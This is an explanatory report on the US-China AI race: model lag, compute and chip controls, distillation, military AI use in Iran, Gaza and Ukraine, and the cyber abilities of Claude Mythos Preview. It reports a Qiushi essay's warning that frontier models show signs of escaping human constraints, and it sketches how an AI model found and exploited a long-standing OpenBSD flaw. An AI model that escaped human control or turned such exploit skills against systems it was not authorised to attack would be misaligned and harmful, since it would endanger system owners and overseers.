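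Timing explains part of this disagreement. The measured lag shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears, then grows until the next one. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested a gap of up to nine months.

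A lag measured in months can also hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, measuring how far it could turn each one into a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

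### What unreleased models hide

Most of these estimates measure the time between release dates, but laboratories have models before they release them. The real American lead is therefore the measured lag, plus the time American laboratories hold models back, minus the time Chinese laboratories do. If the measured lag is seven months, and American laboratories wait four months while Chinese laboratories wait one, the real lead is 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 months.

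Those waiting times are invented, since nobody outside the laboratories knows the real ones, but American releases do get delayed. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). More safety testing before release would shrink the measured gap even if the American laboratories' actual lead stayed the same.

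### Turning months into a ratio

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a way to convert a lag into capability. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours. With T at 3.6 months, the earlier formula for a lead of L months, 2^(L/T), gives these ratios:

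| Lag | Ratio of time horizons | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 1.8 | about 15 hours |
| 7 months | about 3.8 | about 7 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 | about 16 minutes |

The middle row is close to the present gap. The bottom row is the longest lead in Anthropic's good scenario, and it shows why the company thinks such a lead would be worth much more than today's.

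These ratios don't measure military power, because METR tests mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. A model with a horizon 3.8 times as long does not find 3.8 times as many targets. How much these skills help an army depends on its weapons, data and training.

The importance of a gap in time horizons also depends on the length of the task. If breaking into a poorly defended network takes a skilled person five hours, models with horizons of 7 and 27 hours can both often do it. If the task takes 20 hours, perhaps only the second model can. A country with more computing power can also run more copies of its model at once, which the time horizon does not measure.

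### The gap in chips

China is much further behind the United States in compute than in models. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak operations per second, at a standard precision, divided by those of Nvidia's H100. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much.

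The two figures differ because China imports most of the AI chips it uses. With only its own chips, it would have about a fiftieth of the American total compute. It has a sixteenth, so about two-thirds of its compute must come from foreign chips. 80,000 Hours similarly forecasts that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

Differences between individual laboratories matter more for training a frontier model, and they are also large. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times more compute than Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Huawei's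 AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Export controls explain much of the gap. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, from selling them to China. Since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Memory is now the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

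China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as its hidden advantage. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power cannot substitute for missing chips, and points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity anyway. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips.

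China can still get American chips in several ways despite the export controls. In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing told its companies to hold off buying them, to protect the Chinese chip industry. The companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards that fall just below the legal limit, and smugglers brought in others.

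Renting was the largest channel through which Chinese companies got access to restricted chips, because the rules limited where a chip could go but did little to limit who could use it. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data for about 300 rented servers. Washington has since tightened the rental rules, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu postponed releases as a result. If that report is right, the controls slow Chinese laboratories when officials enforce them, contrary to what Nvidia's chief executive and others concluded after DeepSeek's success in 2025.

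### Distillation and other leaks

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. The actual gap is half that, so something besides compute is narrowing it. American officials and companies mostly blame distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers and can also copy its visible reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

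On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation is a common technique and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competitors. China denies that its companies are extracting American capabilities.

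How much distillation helps China keep up is disputed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that it closes roughly half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison makes sense if the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. A 16-fold disadvantage is four doublings, so if the total lag is 13 months, each doubling adds 3.25 months. Four times as many chips would remove two doublings and leave a lag of 6.5 months.

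The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because anything besides chips that helps Chinese laboratories, such as more efficient engineering, good researchers or practice on public tests, would also shorten the 13 months. Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

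Moonshot's Kimi K3 is by far the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Moonshot copied from Claude, but that copying falls far short of explaining how good the model is, since a model that large should be good anyway. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so it needed no new explanation.

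A better test may be coming, because American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and have strengthened their defences against distillation. If China has stayed close mostly by copying, the gap should widen. But Washington tightened the rules on rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

A follower can distil only the models that the leader sells, so distillation can keep it close but cannot by itself put it ahead. Stealing a model's parameters would be much worse for the leader, because the thief would have the model itself, even one the leader had not released, and would need only enough chips to run it.

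Open-weight releases spread AI capabilities without theft, at present mainly from China to other countries. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their best models, so American companies and all other countries can use them. A country with servers and an internet connection but no frontier laboratory can therefore trail the United States by about as much as China's published models do.

China is drawing AI researchers away from the United States more slowly than people tend to assume. Some prominent researchers have returned, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian estimates that pay at leading Chinese laboratories is about an eighth of the American level, and the shortage of chips gives researchers there less room to try out ideas.

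### What China says it wants

The Chinese government's main AI policy is about adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan, published by the State Council in August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, across fields such as industry, science and public services. Chan likewise told Congress that Chinese policymakers are aiming to build the whole chain at home, from chips to applications, rather than to reach AGI.

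Open-weight models fit this aim. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on relations with China, describes a feedback loop in which cheap, freely available models attract users, whose use improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. GLM-5.2 cost less than a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Fable 5. A factory or hospital that needs a competent system at a low price loses little by using one that is six months behind the frontier.

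The H200 decision is perhaps the best evidence that China is not sprinting toward AGI. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying some of the best chips on offer so that Huawei and others would have customers. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the others would want every chip it could get. The decision makes more sense as part of a long effort to become independent of American technology, though China could still sprint later using its own chips.

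The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, say they want AGI, and the Tsinghua University conference where Lin complained about compute was called AGI-Next. After GLM-5.2 appeared, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". Chinese developers also say their models are already speeding up their own research, the process that most worries people who expect a runaway lead.

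China's leaders seem to be taking more interest in such possibilities. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as tools that could help people find and weaponise software flaws. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

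The essay is evidence that the Party considers superintelligence possible, but not that it has decided to build it. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion has a reason to want limits on everyone, but also a reason not to let the United States have one alone. Washington's position is also mixed. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", yet the same administration approved the sale of H200 chips to China.

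A policy of adoption does not keep China away from AGI either. The agents a Chinese manufacturer wants for its engineers are much the same as those Zhipu wants for its researchers. A government that subsidises agents for manufacturers is helping to pay for Zhipu's, whatever goal it sets in its planning documents.

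## Does a better AI model make a stronger military?

The American lead of six or seven months in AI models matters in war only if soldiers can use the better models. To do so, they need secure access, current data, links to the systems their commanders already use, training, a doctrine (an army's agreed way of fighting) and enough weapons to act on the models' output. Any of these can fail, and recent wars include examples of almost every kind of failure.

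### From a model to a strike

Soldiers cannot type secret intelligence into a public chatbot, so either the developer must install its model on a classified network or the military must run an open-weight model on its own servers. A developer may refuse, or insist on conditions that the military rejects. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud. Engineers therefore cannot build them into weapons or field equipment, and soldiers lose access if an enemy cuts the connection. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a reliable connection, but the project is still at an early stage.

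Data is a separate problem, because a model that writes excellent software may have been trained on very few drone images of armoured vehicles. Ukraine has millions of such images and guards them closely. In September 2026 it agreed to let up to 12 British arms companies train AI on 5 million frames of combat footage, but only inside a Ukrainian system that the footage never leaves (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

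Many military AI projects stall between a working prototype and a tool that commanders trust. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that this gap is the Pentagon's biggest obstacle. Battlefield AI has to work with old systems not designed for it, operate under clear legal authority, and keep auditable records. Its users also need enough training to notice when it is wrong.

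Even when all of that works, the slowest step sets the pace. If intelligence staff can find F targets a day, reviewers can check R of them, and the available aircraft and missiles can hit W, then

strikes per day = min(F, R, W)

As an invented example, suppose F is 100, R is 60 and W is 40. If a better model raises F to 1,000, the army still hits 40 targets a day, although they may be better chosen. If the army then gets enough aircraft to hit 400, it can still review only 60, and commanders will be tempted to check each target less carefully.

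### Three theories of who benefits

Political scientists disagree about which of these steps decides who gains from a new technology. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) focuses on how much money a military needs to adopt an innovation and how far it must reorganise. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have ever operated a carrier fleet and the United States has kept its lead for decades. An innovation that is cheap and requires little reorganisation spreads quickly, and its inventor's advantage fades.

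In 2018 Horowitz applied this reasoning to AI. He wrote that if military algorithms stayed close to commercial ones, AI would probably spread quickly and could narrow the military gap between the United States and China. That might not happen if the most important military uses came only from military research, or if compute cost too much for all but the richest countries. China has about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, so the cost of compute may slow it, though much less than it would slow a poorer country.

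Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that a general-purpose technology does not necessarily help laggards catch up. Their main case is electricity. Its military gains came from radios, searchlights, electrical systems for aiming and firing guns, and factories, not from the war-winning weapons many people expected around 1900, such as rays that would explode distant ammunition stores. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year.

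These gains took decades, mainly because armies and navies had to reorganise and train people. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, but it took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. Bradley Fiske, the naval officer who did the most to promote electricity in the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

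Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. In 1904 Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, but it had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans intercepted its marching orders and captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. Russian submarines were close to British ones in quality, which Ding and Dafoe take as evidence that Russia's trouble with electricity did not come only from general backwardness. That evidence is weaker because Russia also depended on Germany for its submarines' engines.

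If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that adoption may be speeding up.

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) emphasizes force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. In his account, armies learned by 1918 to survive modern firepower by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups while other units pinned down the enemy with fire, and defending in depth. Weapons have since become far more lethal, but mostly against armies that neglect these methods. In July 1944, Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy, failed against a deep German defence despite huge superiority in tanks and aircraft. In 1991, American technology was devastating against Iraqi troops who had prepared their positions badly.

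| Theory | What decides who benefits | Effect of a lead of a few months |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Money and readiness to reorganise | Small if rivals can buy or copy the models, larger if only one side can afford them |
| Ding and Dafoe | Civilian industry and a broad supply of engineers | Close to none, since the advantage builds up over decades |
| Biddle | How skilfully troops fight | Small against a skilful enemy, large against one that exposes its forces |

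All three theories predict that a gap of a few months will usually matter little. But none of them was designed for a technology that gives advice. An AI system that helps a staff officer plan an attack is both equipment and part of how the army fights, so it could in principle improve the skill that Biddle treats as separate from technology.

### Generative AI in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first in which the American military used generative AI on a large scale to plan strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* describes the system, drawing on reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian. The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. Anthropic's model Claude, running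 inside Maven, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks, and assessed the legal grounds for each strike.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that Maven cut the time to deliver targeting information from 12 hours to under a minute. In exercises, 20 soldiers using it did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 2,000 people spent a full day on 1,000 targets, each target would get 48 hours of staff time, compared with 29 minutes if 20 people did it.

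Generative AI probably contributed less to this speed than it has been given credit for. The exercises began in 2020, and Georgetown University researchers published the comparison with Iraq in August 2024, a few months before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. Older software, which combined the feeds and recognised objects in pictures, must have produced most of that saving. The opening day of the war also drew on whatever target lists staff had prepared in advance. The pace then fell, since 13,000 targets in a month averages about 430 a day. Nobody can rerun the war without AI, so the number of extra targets AI found is unknown.

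The effect on the war's outcome is easier to judge. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. But Iran kept attacking American forces and the few tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz, and in late November O'Connor found no conclusive victory in sight. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

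The United States was years ahead of Iran in AI and also had far more air power. If those advantages did not settle a war with Iran, half a year's lead in models is unlikely to settle one with China. The comparison has limits, because the first few days might matter much more in a war over Taiwan, and finding ships quickly could be decisive.

The campaign's worst known error came from bad data. On the first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Other reports put the toll above 165. The Pentagon preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk missile probably hit the school, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press investigations. Sources familiar with the inquiry said the strike relied on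 outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and public satellite images show bright murals on its walls.

The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's final findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much Maven or Claude contributed. A more capable model would have received the same outdated coordinates, and could have caught the error only if someone had set it to compare them with recent images. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He thought the greatest risk was that nobody checks the system's answers.

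### Machine vision in Somalia, Gaza and Ukraine

Most of the battlefield evidence concerns older kinds of AI, which recognise objects in pictures or score people from data about them, and do not need a frontier model. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to train such programs on drone footage, and the Pentagon sent them to Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that AI tools reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where reported harm rose after they arrived. He also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. American helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said all three were farm labourers, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven correctly detected the vehicle but could not tell who was inside.

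The Somali figures do not show that AI caused the increase. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and more strikes would have produced more deaths with or without Maven. The Pentagon still classifies which strikes used the algorithms, so nobody outside it can separate the two effects.

The best-known system in Gaza, Lavender, scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and some said they spent around 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied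 using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Lavender made it faster to name people, and the approval step became a formality, as the reviewers' limit in the formula above would predict. No one can say how many civilians died because of the software, since commanders also chose how many bystanders they would accept killing in each strike. A more accurate program would have made fewer errors but would not have changed that choice.

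The best evidence that AI can make a weapon more effective comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones usually need a radio link to a pilot, and Russian jamming can cut that link in the last seconds of an attack. An AI module lets the pilot select a target and hand control to software. The software then compares the camera's pictures with stored examples and steers the drone to the target without the link. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman stresses that the software does not understand the situation as a pilot would.

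According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At 20 per cent, an army needs an average of five drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs about 1.3. Part of this improvement comes from a loose definition of a hit, since Ukrainian forces often accept a strike within a reasonable radius of the target instead of on a particular point. The software also lets less skilled pilots operate the drones.

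A Ukrainian trial in 2026 gave a similar result. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and strike it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed at least two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven did. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³, which at p = 0.75 is about 84 per cent, close to six out of seven. Seven companies are too few for a precise estimate, and the target vehicle did not return fire as one might in combat.

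The ministry also announced that hits by AI-guided drones had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but did not give the starting number. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a former Ukrainian defence minister's figure for the share of battlefield strikes made by drones, but that figure includes all drones, many of which are steered by human pilots. Neither figure shows how much of Ukraine's defence depends on AI.

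None of this required a lead in frontier models. Ukraine, which has no frontier laboratory, retrained publicly available models on its own combat footage, Breaking Defense (2025) reports. Its drones scored several times as many hits each, while Russia developed similar weapons. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, says that Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, though automatic target recognition still makes many errors. Horowitz's theory fits this case well, because the innovation was cheap and both sides adopted it within a few years. The gain has not yet ended the war, which Biddle's theory would also predict.

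### The Pentagon's plan, and its quarrel with Anthropic

In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to make the newest AI models available within 30 days of public release. He set up a monthly board that can waive rules not required by law, and gave officials who refuse a request for data seven days to justify the refusal. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

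One of the strategy's seven opening projects offers leading models to all three million of the department's military and civilian personnel. Another aims to use AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

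Hegseth's orders directly address access, data and integration, where he expected bureaucracy to be the main obstacle. They give less guidance on what to do when a faster army runs out of useful targets. He asked for measures of "mission impact", but speed of deployment and rates of use are much easier to measure. Funding is also in doubt, because The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not match the strategy.

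Hegseth also told officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, the first developer with frontier models on classified networks, refused because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, hours before the bombing of Iran began, the administration announced it would remove the company from the government's supply chain.

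The formal order came on 3 March. It gave the department 180 days to remove every Anthropic product from its systems and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in Iran because it had no replacement ready.

In mid-July the Air Force told several of the largest defence contractors to remove Anthropic products from software in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, adds that the National Security Agency kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model, partly because officials feared losing ground in cyber operations without it.

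The courts then split over the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California set one aside, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It ruled that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating the product, even without bad intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban as in force, so the Air Force's August reversal gives them little protection. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

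The Pentagon gave itself about six months to replace one AI supplier, nearly as long as China's lag behind the United States in AI models. A few companies hold the national lead in AI, so a dispute between one of them and its government can deprive the military of the best model faster than a foreign rival can catch up. The loss is smaller if another American model is nearly as good, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with several other developers. Even so, officers have to learn the new system and engineers have to test it.

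### What is known about China's armed forces

China's armed forces publish less about how they use AI, and they have not fought a major war since 1979. In their March 2026 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI. The Cipher Brief lists autonomous drones and swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own movements, among China's military priorities. It also cites a finding by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank with a hawkish reputation, that the Chinese military is using DeepSeek as part of modernising its health services.

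Procurement records suggest wider interest. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could perform combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Tenders and exhibition models show what an army wants to buy rather than what its units can do. The same caution applies to Hegseth's strategy, though the Americans have also used their systems in a war.

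China's open-weight models remove one obstacle the Pentagon faced, because an army can run them on its classified servers without the developer's permission. The American military could do the same with American or even Chinese open-weight models, but these are weaker than the best models on sale.

The Cipher Brief goes further and exaggerates about both countries when it claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military tomorrow while the United States "has to pass a bill first". The Pentagon used Claude in combat without a new law, and a Chinese ministry's authority over a company does not produce clean data or trained officers. The United States also has data from two decades of operations, which Hegseth counts among its main advantages, but much of it comes from campaigns against insurgents and may be a poor guide to fighting the Chinese navy.

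### Weeks or years?

Anthropic's policy paper on 2028 expects new AI abilities to reach military use within weeks, while The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" because armies take years to absorb AI. The two estimates differ partly because they cover different work. Replacing a model with a better one can be quick if the system around it already works, but building that system, teaching thousands of people to use it and deciding how to fight with it is slow.

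Maven took years to build, but adding a new model to it was faster. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, so by the Iran war it had spent almost nine years on data, software and training. Claude arrived late in that period, and the first strikes on Iran came less than 16 months after Anthropic partnered with Palantir. The next model should take less time to add, and Hegseth's 30-day rule is plausible for software of this kind, but nobody has published figures showing that the Pentagon meets it.

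Ukraine's drones also support the faster view, since the new guidance went from trials to mass use during the war. But Ukraine is fighting for its survival and can see within days whether a change works, while peacetime armies learn more slowly. The limits on battlefield connections and the difficulty of removing Claude fit the slower view.

These speeds together determine whether the country that leads in models also leads in deploying them. Suppose the leading country gets a model 6.5 months before its rival but takes 24 months to put it to use, while the rival takes only 12. The rival's army then has a working system after 18.5 months, 5.5 months before the leader's. If both armies have already built the surrounding systems and need only one month to install a new model, the leader keeps its full 6.5-month lead. A lead in models therefore becomes more valuable as armies get better at adoption,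 contrary to the usual assumption that adoption makes the model matter less.

Even then, the better model has to improve performance on the task. The time-horizon figures suggest that a model half a year ahead can complete software tasks several times longer. That could matter for writing new drone software to counter a new kind of jamming, but much less for recognising a tank, which older models already do fairly well. The gap is most likely to matter where the work on both sides is software, since the army that finds an answer first can send it to every unit overnight.

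### AI that designs weapons

AI could also speed up weapons research. Another of Hegseth's seven projects, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons "in hours not years". If that worked, a lead in AI models would produce a lead in weapons. Each unit's slow adoption of AI would then matter less, because soldiers can fire a missile that AI helped design without using a language model themselves.

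Faster research shortens only part of the process of making a weapon. Suppose a missile programme takes ten years, with four for design and software, two for testing, and four for building factories and producing enough missiles. If AI makes the design and software work ten times as fast, that stage takes 0.4 years and the whole programme takes 6.4. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only about another four months. To cut the total from years to hours, AI would also have to speed up test flights, supply chains and factories.

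Some weapons come much closer to Hegseth's target. Engineers can change the guidance software on a Ukrainian drone without building a new factory, and test it on the next flight. Cheap drones also use mostly commercial parts. For these, faster research could turn a lead of a few months into better weapons almost immediately, provided the army has the drones to carry the new software. China would start with an advantage because it makes most of the world's small commercial drones.

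AI's effect on factories is the best reason to doubt Ding and Dafoe's timetable. They expect higher productivity to be one of the main ways AI affects war, as it was with electricity, but only after decades. Electric motors could not plan the new factory layouts they required or train the workers. AI might do some of both, and it already writes most of the code at leading laboratories. If it can also run experiments, design tools and direct robots, the gains could come much sooner than Ding and Dafoe expect. Aschenbrenner's forecast of armies hopelessly outclassed within years depends on something like this happening.

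No country has yet shown on an industrial scale that a better AI model makes a stronger military. The United States had mostly run out of targets in Iran within five months, but building missiles still took factories, explosives and skilled workers. To see whether a lead in AI is becoming a lead in arms, a government could track how long new weapons take to go from design to mass production. That time would change before any battle tested the result.

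## Has an AI lead already mattered in cyber conflict?

Better AI models improve weapons fastest in cyber conflict, because the weapons are software and don't need a factory. An AI agent can search a program for a vulnerability (a flaw an intruder could use) and then write an exploit (code that uses the flaw). The program's owner can run the same search and write a patch to fix the flaw. An AI lead could therefore help an attacker or a defender, and some evidence of how much has emerged since April 2026.

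### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies then searched the files, starting with the highest rated. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

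One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD checked where each reported range ended but not where it started. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD then treated the number as both very low and very high. It deleted the only entry in a list, tried to add to the empty list, and crashed. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

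The bigger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to do this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any laboratory that builds a good enough coding model will also get a model that can hack, even if it doesn't intend to.

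*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

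How far ahead this put Anthropic depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with an error range of three to 13 months. Its lead in finding flaws was much less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and other models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already run several AI scanners. Mythos Preview gave them five reports, only one of which was a genuine vulnerability, and its severity was low. The security expert Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier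 on Security, that it is simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

A defender mainly needs to find flaws and fix them, while an attacker also needs a working exploit. Anthropic's lead was clearest in writing exploits, the skill attackers need more, which makes the decision to restrict the model easier to understand. A working exploit also helps defenders by proving that a flaw is real, which saves time for whoever checks the report.

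### Who got it first, and what they fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the first organisations to get access, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. During this period, called the defender's window, the leader can find and fix flaws before others have a comparable model.

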